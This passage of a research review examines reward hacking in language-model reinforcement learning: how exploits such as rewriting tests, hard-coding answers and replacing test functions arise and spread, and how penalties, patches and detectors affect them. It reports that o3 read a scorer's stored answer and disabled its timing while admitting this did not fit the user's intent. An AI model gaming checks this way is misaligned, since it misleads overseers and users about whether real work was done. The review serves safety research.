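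The two words led to different results because each came with a different behaviour. In the first case, the model put "Certainly!" before mostly sound working. In the second, it wrote Python code that it had no way to run and then made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. For each phrase, they compared the average true reward of responses containing it with the average for all responses. Common phrases that went with worse answers caused a collapse, while those that went with better answers usually caused a plateau. Less common phrases that went with worse answers became rarer during training and did no harm, even though the checker accepted every response that contained them. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses, so even an exploit that starts out this common can die out. As the model learns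 to answer correctly, it can move away from the style of response in which the exploit occurs.

Another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review used programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but accuracy on separate problems hardly changed. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps.

### From first sample to takeover

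Training can't reinforce an exploit until the policy has produced it, and when that happens is partly luck. In another experiment from the review, researchers trained a policy on mathematics problems ten times against the same language model judge, changing only the random seed. Five runs collapsed. In most of these, the policy settled within about 170 steps on giving empty answers, which the judge accepted.

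How strongly GRPO reinforces an exploit depends on the other responses to the same prompt. As noted earlier, a lone success among 16 responses gets an advantage of almost four standard deviations. If eight of the other responses are honest solutions and seven fail, the exploit and each honest solution get an advantage of only 0.9 standard deviations. Exploits therefore get the strongest reinforcement on problems the model can rarely solve, which is one reason easier training problems can change the end state.

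Training makes a failed exploit less likely to be repeated. The models in *From Rebound to Remedy* spent roughly their first ten steps rewriting tests in ways that still failed, and training discouraged this. The exploit that later became common was to replace the tests with print statements, which pass regardless of what the program does.

As a working exploit becomes more common, it appears in more groups of responses, and training reinforces it more often. It also spreads to prompts where the policy has never used it, because the same parameters produce every response. The reinforcement weakens when nearly all responses to a prompt use the exploit, since they then receive the same score, but by then there may be hardly any legitimate solutions left to reinforce.

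A deliberately simple model describes the spread. Suppose each step adds a constant c to the log-odds of the exploit:

logit(p_t) = logit(p₀) + c · t

The table uses c = 0.1. It also gives the number of steps needed for a 50% chance that the exploit has appeared at least once, assuming the policy writes 256 responses per step and the exploit's probability stays constant over those steps.

| Starting probability | Steps to an even chance of a first appearance | Steps from there to half of responses |
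|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 | 92 |
| 1 in a million | about 2,700 | 138 |

Making an exploit 100 times rarer multiplies the wait for its first appearance by 100. But once the policy has sampled an exploit that earns more reward than the alternatives, that extra rarity adds only 46 steps to its spread. The spread is hard to see at first, because an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 responses takes 46 steps to reach 1%. It takes another 46 to reach half, and another 46 to reach 99%.

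The constant rate is a high estimate of how fast a very rare exploit can grow. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000, only about one step in 39 contains an example, so to sustain that rate the first success would have to change the policy enough for the exploit to recur soon. In the gradient model used earlier for the KL penalty, the log-odds grow in proportion to p(1 − p), and an exploit that starts 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to spread. Real runs may fall anywhere between these two cases. If the checker is sound, even a long run may contain no exploit to find.

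*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tracks coding agents over repeated revisions of their work, not over training. The agents built systems such as databases and compilers, revising them against visible tests. Hidden tests then combined the same features. More revision steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the gap widened.

These agents were already trained, however, and each step produced another candidate program without changing the model's parameters. In one compiler task, the search had already found a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. It instead selected a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, which scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the hidden ones. An exploit has to succeed only once in such a search, because the search can keep that program and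 discard the rest, whereas in training one success only makes the exploit more likely next time. The SpecBench results are therefore closer to best-of-n sampling than to a long training run.

### What moves the onset

Real training runs don't follow the constant-rate model closely. The SimHack dataset of Deng and colleagues covers 33 training recipes, and most of its runs share one loophole. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the model's program, but the prompt doesn't include the function, so the model can write its own. The reward also counts a program as successful if it passes the model's own tests.

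Some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach the halfway line than models that hacked less, so the starting rate of hacking did not determine the onset. Drawing more responses per prompt could bring the onset forward, perhaps because it helps the policy find the exploit sooner. These runs had a KL penalty, but usually with β = 0.001, far too weak to suppress an exploit that earns a high reward.

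To predict the onset for a new recipe, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that follows the probabilities of three outcomes on each problem: a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. It starts from the rates they measured before training and repeats four operations:

1. Draw a batch of outcomes from the current probabilities.
2. Compare each outcome's reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
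3. Work out how this batch would shift the log-odds of solving and of hacking on every problem, including those outside the batch.
4. Apply the shift and move on to the next batch.

If Δ is the amount by which training has already changed the log-odds of a hack on some problem, the next change is roughly proportional to

A · Δ + b

A and b depend on the outcomes in the batch, and the researchers learn how from real runs. If A were always zero and b never changed, the simulator would be the constant-rate model. In the full simulator, growth can speed up, slow down or reverse, and success on one problem can make hacking more likely on another.

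They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Both averages include the slow-learning recipe, for which every prediction had zero error. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the simulator's error is still about half as large.

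The simulator can also identify problems from which hacking is especially likely to spread. In a second environment, where the model could pass by satisfying only the examples in the prompt, the top-ranked problem was to count the ways to colour a grid. One response returned the right answers for three specific grids and 0 for all others. Such hard-coded answers were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but they eventually dominated training.

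The simulator's most practical use was choosing the order of the training problems. The researchers used it to select the four orders mentioned earlier, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average. Accuracy without hacking, measured before the onset, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms than with the four ordinary orders. The common practice of putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this practice leaves the hard problems for late in the run, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with a hack the policy has already discovered.

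This result concerns only the onset of hacking. All the orders used the same problems with the same loophole, so the exploit still earned just as much reward when the delay ended. The count of hacks also includes correct programs that come with a rigged test, so the onset doesn't exactly mark when true performance begins to suffer.

### How much depends on the starting model

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model learns before reinforcement learning begins. The task is an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can solve the problem honestly by filling in the missing expression, or it can hack the task by changing the target to a number it has already reached or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The true reward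 is easy to compute by checking the expression against the original problem.

Only two of the eight directly trained models learned to hack. The other six improved at the real task, although the loophole was open to them throughout.

Developers often begin by fine-tuning a model on examples written by a stronger one. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, this step led some models that had resisted hacking to begin doing it. The team collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, of which about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on these solutions, the models that had resisted still started reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero. But two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, began to hack within 100 steps and peaked at 80% to 90%. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B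 stayed near zero throughout.

The examples also influenced which exploit a model learned. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always rewrote the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack without any examples always changed the target.

When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, hacking in the 7-billion-parameter model stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning run. True success reached about 78%, the highest of any version they tested. The checker was just as faulty as before, but the model was less likely to try the exploit, and that was enough to keep hacking from becoming dominant during this run.

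Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating examples. All three models began hacking later with 5% than with the higher shares. Llama 3.2 3B still reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every share, so having fewer cheating examples only delayed its hacking. The two Qwen models levelled off at about 19% and 40% with 5% cheating examples, and at 45% to 52% with more. For these two, having fewer cheating examples also lowered the final rate, at least within the length of these runs.

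The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% when it was trained on the larger dataset, which had nearly 190 cheating examples (1.2%). In the smaller dataset, 100 cheating examples (5%) were enough to raise the rate to about 80%.

The resistance of Llama 3.1 8B also affects how to interpret the wider evidence, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. If Qwen models pick up exploits more readily than others, takeovers will look more common in this literature than they are across models.

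Hacking also carried over to other programming tasks. A Qwen coding model was tested on a standard benchmark before training and after the full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with hard-coded answers rose from 4% to 41%. Hard-coding differs from the exploits in the arithmetic game, so the model had learned something broader than a single exploit.

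### What changes before the exploit spreads

A model may also become able to exploit a checker some time before it does so regularly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three loopholes. One loophole let a program return a special object that counts as equal to anything, including the expected answer. They measured true success with a complete set of tests.

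True success peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy score climbed to 0.86. Sustained hacking began only at about step 164, when at least a quarter of responses passed the incomplete tests but failed almost all of the complete ones. True success therefore began falling about 60 steps before the exploits became common. During those steps, the model wrote more and more programs that fitted the incomplete tests but only partly solved the problem.

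This failure is less abrupt than the pass-or-fail picture suggests. The reward here was the share of tests passed, so a program could earn a little more by fitting the tests a little better. A checker that gives partial credit can behave somewhat like a reward model before an outright exploit takes over.

At regular points in the run, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the answers. The model's scores passed a set threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting test results, and step 103 for explaining exploits.

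These scores helped predict hacking before it was visible. When fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 37% if the model had scored highly on all three questions for many of the hacked solutions, and 5% if it rarely had. The questions also revealed more than the model's written reasoning during training, which left out about a third of the exploits the model could explain when asked.

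The measurements give a rough check on the constant-rate model. Hacking rose from about 25% of responses at step 164 to 40% at step 180, an increase in log-odds of about 0.04 per step. In a separate branch of the run, Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests for 80 steps, which cut hacking to 3%, and then restored the faulty ones. Hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, an increase in log-odds of about 0.11 per step. The model and the loopholes were the same, but hacking spread more than twice as fast the second time. The model's answers to the three questions had hardly changed while it trained on the complete tests, so it apparently did not have to rediscover the exploits.

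Hacking levelled off near 65%, whereas under the constant-rate model it would approach 100%. But the whole rise happened in about the last 60 steps, which is too short a period to show that hacking would have stayed at 65%.

### Why some biases take hold sooner

The same pattern of discovery and spread appears when a language model judges responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to such a judge. The bias added 0.5 to a response's normal score if the response had a certain feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for itself, or a set format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias on two datasets, one of healthcare questions and one of general instructions.

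They placed the onset at the point where two things had happened: the biased score had pulled clearly ahead of the normal one, and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. It ranged from step 68 to step 478:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Healthcare | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
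| Healthcare | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each dataset, runs with lower ratios had later onsets. There were only six runs, but the result agrees with what Egashira and colleagues found for their planted phrases. Rewarding good work also spreads the features that are common in it, and it hinders the spread of features that are common in poor work.

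How soon a bias takes hold and how fast it then spreads are separate matters. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after the onset. The set format spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, an increase in log-odds of 0.004 per step. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made almost no difference to this. The format probably spread slowly because it was hard for the model to produce. When simply asked for each feature, the starting model managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

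Hacking never appeared in the remaining two of the eight combinations (blessings in the instruction dataset and the set format in the healthcare dataset). Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were so rare in their settings that the policy would have needed many more steps to discover them. The runs don't show whether hacking was only delayed or would never have taken hold.

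## Repairing the reward and penalising exploits while training continues

The countermeasures discussed so far mostly leave a faulty reward in place for the whole run. Developers can also repair the reward as the policy changes, by retraining the reward model or closing loopholes in a checker. They can also penalise responses that cheat. Most of the impossibility arguments assume a fixed proxy, so they don't apply directly to a run with repairs. But in practice, each repair may just lead to another exploit.

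### Retraining the reward model on new responses

Iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is one way to keep a reward model reliable as the policy drifts. Researchers collect judgements of the policy's new responses, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, asked whether this solves overoptimisation, postpones it or leads to the same problem in new forms.

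As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large gold reward model stood in for human judges. It had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better response in each pair.
2. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on these comparisons, in some versions together with earlier ones.
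3. They trained a policy against the new proxy for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had drifted more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high drift if the policy had restarted from the original model. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed, with little further improvement after the third round.

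Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, perhaps partly because it gave the fourth reward model four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons, with the amount of data held constant, also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Judgements of an optimised policy's responses were therefore more useful than the same number of judgements of the original model's responses.

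The starting policy also mattered, and starting each round from the original model was the most reliable option. A policy carried over from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, despite newer reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. A better reward model can't reinforce good responses that the policy no longer produces.

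Recovery is possible if enough good behaviour remains. Beigi and colleagues achieved it by switching to complete tests, but the repair worked only while those tests were in place.

Retraining did more than delay overoptimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, because true performance was higher at the same amount of drift. But the proxy's scores still diverged from the gold model's at high drift in every round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every design. The gold model's judgements were also almost free and correct by definition, whereas human judges are expensive and make mistakes. Retraining can't correct an error that the judges themselves share.

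### Adding penalties as exploits appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried a repair that needs no new human judgements. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the original reward model and adds penalties during the run:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, along with their scores, and looks for undesirable patterns that training is reinforcing.
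2. If it finds the same pattern in responses to at least two prompts, it can write a penalty describing the pattern.
3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the current penalties, and the training program subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each match.
4. The program drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks that a program can't check, counselling patients and writing short stories. Outside benchmarks served as estimates of true performance:

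| Task | Reward | Best score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, the final benchmark scores were higher than the best scores without them.

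With the penalties, rarer patterns disappeared within a few steps, but the most common persisted at low rates. Counselling replies still showed almost two of the 20 listed patterns on average, compared with more than four without penalties. The runs were too short to show the long-run outcome, and the method can't penalise a pattern until it has appeared in several responses.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring response that showed none of the listed patterns with a response that showed at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and trained a new reward model. The policy exploited this one too, and benchmark scores again rose and then fell. Most of the exploits differed from those in the first run.

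This is good evidence that correcting known exploits can leave others in place. It is weaker evidence against retraining in general, because the new comparisons contained no new human judgements. The preferred responses had to score well under the old reward model, so the new model could repeat any errors that were not on the list. Wolf and colleagues instead collected new judgements of whatever the policy wrote, which could correct errors that nobody had identified.

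### A patch after every exploit

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that countermeasures only delay exploits. The researchers built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real rules with known loopholes. In those 32, they removed the amendments that had closed the loopholes and tested whether a model would rediscover the strategies the amendments were meant to stop. In one simulation, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply under an airline's ticket rules.

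Training follows a repeated cycle:

1. The policy reads the rules, the scoring criteria and any patches added so far, then writes several plans.
2. A language model acts as a simulator. It translates each plan into actions, works out their consequences and gives the plan a score.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns a reward of 0. Any other valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank among the valid plans.
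4. Whenever a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the program adds a patch intended to close it, and the policy sees this patch in the next iteration.

The main measure is recall, the share of the removed amendments for which the run found a matching strategy. In standard runs of ten iterations, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters averaged 61% recall across the 32 historical simulations.

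Liu and colleagues then multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed recall. Even at 20 times the original penalties, the model found most of the historical loopholes.

They tested other defences on three simulations, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Without a defence, average recall of the historical amendments was 0.70. The best defence, lowering the sampling temperature to make the plans less varied, reduced recall to 0.57. KL penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.5 left it between 0.67 and 0.73. Each simulation appears to have ten historical amendments, so these figures correspond to finding 21 of 30 without a defence, 17 with the lower temperature and 20 to 22 with KL penalties.

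The researchers also extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five simulations:

| Simulation | Loopholes found | Iteration with the best score | Pass rate in the last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The best scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept appearing throughout the runs. Many patches blocked the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism in place. Later plans often used the same mechanism while following the patches' wording more closely, although these plans scored low.

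### What the loophole count measures

These results show that closing loopholes one at a time can fail to exhaust them, even over 100 iterations. But the design gives the policy a strong incentive to find new exploits, because repeating a patched one earns nothing and a plan earns extra for beating every earlier score. In ordinary training, a policy that finds an exploit that increases its reward can keep using it and has no particular reason to look for another.

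Recall also counts every loophole found during a run, so it can never fall and doesn't measure how often the final policy exploits the rules. In four of the five longer runs, the pass rate in the last iteration was zero, although the number of loopholes found had kept growing.

The starting model could find many of the loopholes before training. When Liu and colleagues sampled the same number of plans from it, recall across the 32 historical simulations was 54%, compared with 61% after training. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so it is unlikely to reduce recall much below 54%. The small effect of KL penalties here is therefore weak evidence of how well they limit an exploit that starts out rare.

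The result for larger penalties has a simpler explanation. They apply only to particular bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, and an exploit that avoids those outcomes loses nothing. Suppose an honest plan scores 40, exploit A scores 100 without triggering a penalty, and exploit B scores 120 but triggers a penalty of 10:

| Penalty multiplier | Honest plan | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|---|
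| 1 | 40 | 100 | 110 |
| 20 | 40 | 100 | −80 |

The larger penalty makes exploit B unattractive, but exploit A then ranks first. Increasing the penalty further wouldn't help the honest plan. The reward depends largely on rank, so a larger penalty matters only if it changes the order of the plans or stops one from beating the previous best score.

One language model, Gemini 3 Flash, both simulated the consequences of each plan and judged whether a strategy matched a historical amendment. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of 100 judgments about matches and accepted about 90% of the simulator's readings of the plans. These checks make the recall figures reasonably credible, but they don't show that the strategies would work in the real world.

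Liu and colleagues conclude that standard training-time defences were insufficient in their simulations, but say this doesn't prove that no defence can work. In their explanation, the defences slowed or narrowed the search without changing what the training rewarded.

### Easier problems and a longer run

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide evidence that a countermeasure can do more than delay an exploit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where it could replace the function that tests its code, the same kind of loophole as in the main SimHack environment. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, whether it solved the problem or replaced the test function.

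The researchers made three training sets of 992 problems each. The starting model scored 20% on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set. They did ten training runs on each set and counted a run as hacking if exploits became more common than correct solutions or if correct solutions largely disappeared.

Without any detector or penalty for cheating, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, but only six of the ten on the easy set did. On the easy set, hacking also started about 70 steps later on average. If the two sets were equally prone to hacking, all four runs without hacking would be on the easy set about 4% of the time, so the evidence for a difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

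Wong and colleagues extended training on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps to test whether the clean runs were only slower to start hacking. Hacking and performance on test problems hardly changed in any run. The extra 400 steps were more than five times the average delay, so the result is much better evidence about the end state than most studies provide.

The extension is still limited to ten runs of one small model, and the researchers didn't extend the runs on the other sets. The learning rate was also scheduled to fall during training. If it was already close to zero after 400 steps, the extension was a weaker test than its length suggests.

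GRPO helps explain the difference because it reinforces a successful exploit more strongly when fewer other responses pass. The reinforcement is about twice as strong when 20% of responses pass as when 49% do.

Another experiment shows a sharper effect of difficulty. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with language models judging the answers. They had first fine-tuned the model to produce 14 kinds of empty or meaningless response that some judges wrongly accepted. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, an exploit took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none.

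Training reinforces a response only if it passes more often than the average for its group. One judge accepted a response consisting only of an opening brace on 63% of problems. Before the extra fine-tuning, the model solved about 17% of the hard problems, so a 63% chance of passing was a large improvement. But it solved 76% of the easy ones, where the brace would usually earn less than an honest attempt, so training would tend to discourage it. These runs lasted only 300 steps, so they don't show whether exploits would appear later.

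### When detection makes cheating pay less

A detector can change how the rewards for different responses compare without changing the problems. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by taking the correct label for each response, exploit or not, and flipping it at random in a fixed share of cases. The training program subtracted 3 from the reward of any flagged response, the same amount it gave for passing the tests.

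The model solved about 35% of problems honestly at the point where hacking usually took off. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, the average rewards were:

- exploit: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80
- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Exploits always earned the full reward of 3.5 before the penalty, while honest attempts passed only 35% of the time. The detector caught 90% of exploits and wrongly flagged 10% of honest attempts. After penalties, honest attempts therefore earned a higher reward on average, but an exploit that escaped detection still earned much more than an honest attempt that failed.

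The same calculation gives the results at other levels of accuracy:

| Detector accuracy | Average reward for an exploit | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |

In general, if the model solves a share p of problems, the detector has accuracy a and the penalty is F, honest attempts pay more when

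F · (2a − 1) > 3 · (1 − p)

With F = 3, the detector must be right more than 82.5% of the time when the model solves 35% of problems (p = 0.35). This threshold rises to 90% if the model solves only 20% and falls to about 76% if it solves 49%, so easier problems reduce the accuracy needed. A larger penalty also helps, as long as the detector does better than chance.

If the penalty is too small, an exploit still earns more reward than an honest attempt. With a penalty of F = 1.5 and a 90% accurate detector, an exploit earns 2.15 on average and an honest attempt 1.40. This agrees with Wong and colleagues' experiments with real detectors, in which models learned to cheat despite small penalties.

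More accurate simulated detectors led to less hacking and better performance after training. Even those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Most runs with a basic version of a real detector still ended in hacking.

The calculation assumes that the detector's accuracy stays the same throughout training. This holds if its errors are random, because they contain no pattern for a model to learn. However, training against a real detector can teach a model to evade it, so the detector's accuracy before training is not enough to show that honest attempts will keep receiving more reward than exploits.

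Better detectors did help in two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions, and the exploit was to agree with a patient's mistaken suggestion. Combining easier questions with a more capable judge that flagged more responses reduced hacking by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other task, writing biographies, a similar combination reduced the rate of invented facts by about 86 points, but changes to a different type of detector reduced it by only 9. Wong and colleagues stress that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance, and that detectors can't replace careful design of the training tasks.

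### Which behaviour pays best

These experiments suggest that a countermeasure changes the policy's final behaviour when it changes which behaviour earns the most reward on average. If an exploit still earns the most, the countermeasure mainly delays it. A sufficiently strong fixed KL penalty can also change the final behaviour, because the penalty for drift can exceed the reward the policy would gain by using the exploit more often.

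The comparison has to use the rewards a model can actually obtain. In the medical task, a correct answer earned 1 and agreement with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5, so always answering correctly was the best strategy in principle. But because half of the patients' suggestions were correct, always agreeing would earn about 0.75 on average. The starting model scored only 25% on the standard training questions, so it earned more reward by agreeing than by relying on its own medical knowledge. A more capable model might do better by answering honestly.

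A repair also has to cover every exploit within the model's reach. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one of the exploits they had planted, and in each run the model came to rely on a different one. The extra fine-tuning had made these alternatives unusually common, so the result doesn't show how quickly a model would discover a replacement on its own. But it shows that blocking the highest-reward exploit isn't enough if the next one still earns more reward than honest work. The same problem appeared when Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model and when Liu and colleagues added patches.

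Closing many ways to exploit the reward at once can make honest work the better option. In tests of AI agents that use tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that restricting file access, protecting the evaluation code and making other changes reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, while task success stayed at about 83%. However, the agents weren't learning during the tests, so they had no chance to adapt to the restrictions over thousands of attempts.

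*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a similar approach during a large training run. Before training, the developers used an agent to search for exploits and repaired the affected tasks over several rounds. During training, they kept inspecting the models' work and fixing weaknesses. A separate grader set a response's reward to zero whenever it confirmed cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of responses throughout the run for both models.

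Giving zero reward to responses that a grader flags as exploits can be enough to make cheating score worse than honest attempts. Suppose the checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the grader never flags an honest response. If the grader catches a share a of exploits, an exploit gets an average reward of 1 − a, while an honest attempt averages p, the model's success rate. Honest attempts therefore score higher on average when a exceeds 1 − p. The grader has to catch more than 65% of exploits if the model succeeds 35% of the time, and more than 95% if the model succeeds 5% of the time.

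The 2% figure counts only cheating that the grader confirmed, so the true rate could be higher. Without a comparable run that lacked the repairs, we also can't tell how much cheating they prevented. Still, the figure is evidence from a developer's main training run that detected cheating can stay rare while the policy continues to improve.

The condition doesn't precisely predict the outcome of every run. On Wong and colleagues' easy problems, an honest attempt initially earned about 2 on average, while a successful exploit earned 3.5. Yet in four of the ten runs, the model never adopted the exploit. As a model learns to solve more problems honestly, it has less to gain from an exploit, and training may never reinforce the exploit enough for it to spread. Narrowing the difference in reward can therefore prevent hacking in some runs, while rewarding honest work more than exploits creates an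 incentive against hacking in all of them.

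## What the record of leading AI models shows

Xiaomi's 2% figure is unusual because it comes from inside a training run. Other developers and outside testers mostly publish results for finished models, which earn no reward for cheating on the tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, treats cheating on its tests as evidence of behaviour that training rewarded. The rate of cheating is only a rough guide to that behaviour, because it also depends on how closely the test resembles the training tasks and on any later training against cheating. Such a test also measures the model only once, after training has ended, so it can't show when hacking began or whether it was still increasing.

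Published figures don't show a steady rise in reward hacking since 2025, even though developers have spent more on reinforcement learning. This counts against the idea that more reinforcement learning always leads to more reward hacking, although changes in the tests make any trend hard to measure.

### METR's results from 2025

METR focused on o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. On HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of roughly 30% or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

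METR offers several possible reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. The tasks were also harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software. Because the same model can cheat very rarely on one test and often on another, a fair comparison of two models has to use the same test for both.

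One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program searched the running scorer for that answer and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that the scorer relied on to measure time, so the program appeared to be almost infinitely fast. When METR asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had no information about what its designers wanted, o3 could recognise that it was cheating and still cheated.

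Instructions made little difference. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites METR's finding that the rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer likely intended. The difference is just three attempts, so it doesn't show that the instruction made cheating more likely, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem.

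METR's counts may also be too low. To check its methods, METR searched a set of runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Two cases of cheating turned up in both searches, two more only in the language model's search, and one only in the score check.

METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but hadn't measured the overall frequency of cheating across models. Its report is therefore a useful baseline for o3 but weaker evidence of a trend.

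### Newer models and changing tests

Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning exploit loopholes more often than models without that training. This doesn't show that every further increase in such training makes the problem worse. Testing that would require comparing how often successive models exploit loopholes on the same tasks.

System cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, sometimes allow such a comparison. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for programming problems that have no honest solution:

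| Model | No instruction about hacking | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Mythos Preview, the newer model, hacked less than all its predecessors. But the four rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 attempts per setting. In that case, the first gap would be three attempts and the second seven, and either could be due to chance. The problems are also impossible to pass honestly, so the rates measure how often the models cheat when cheating is the only way to succeed, not how often they cheat in ordinary work.

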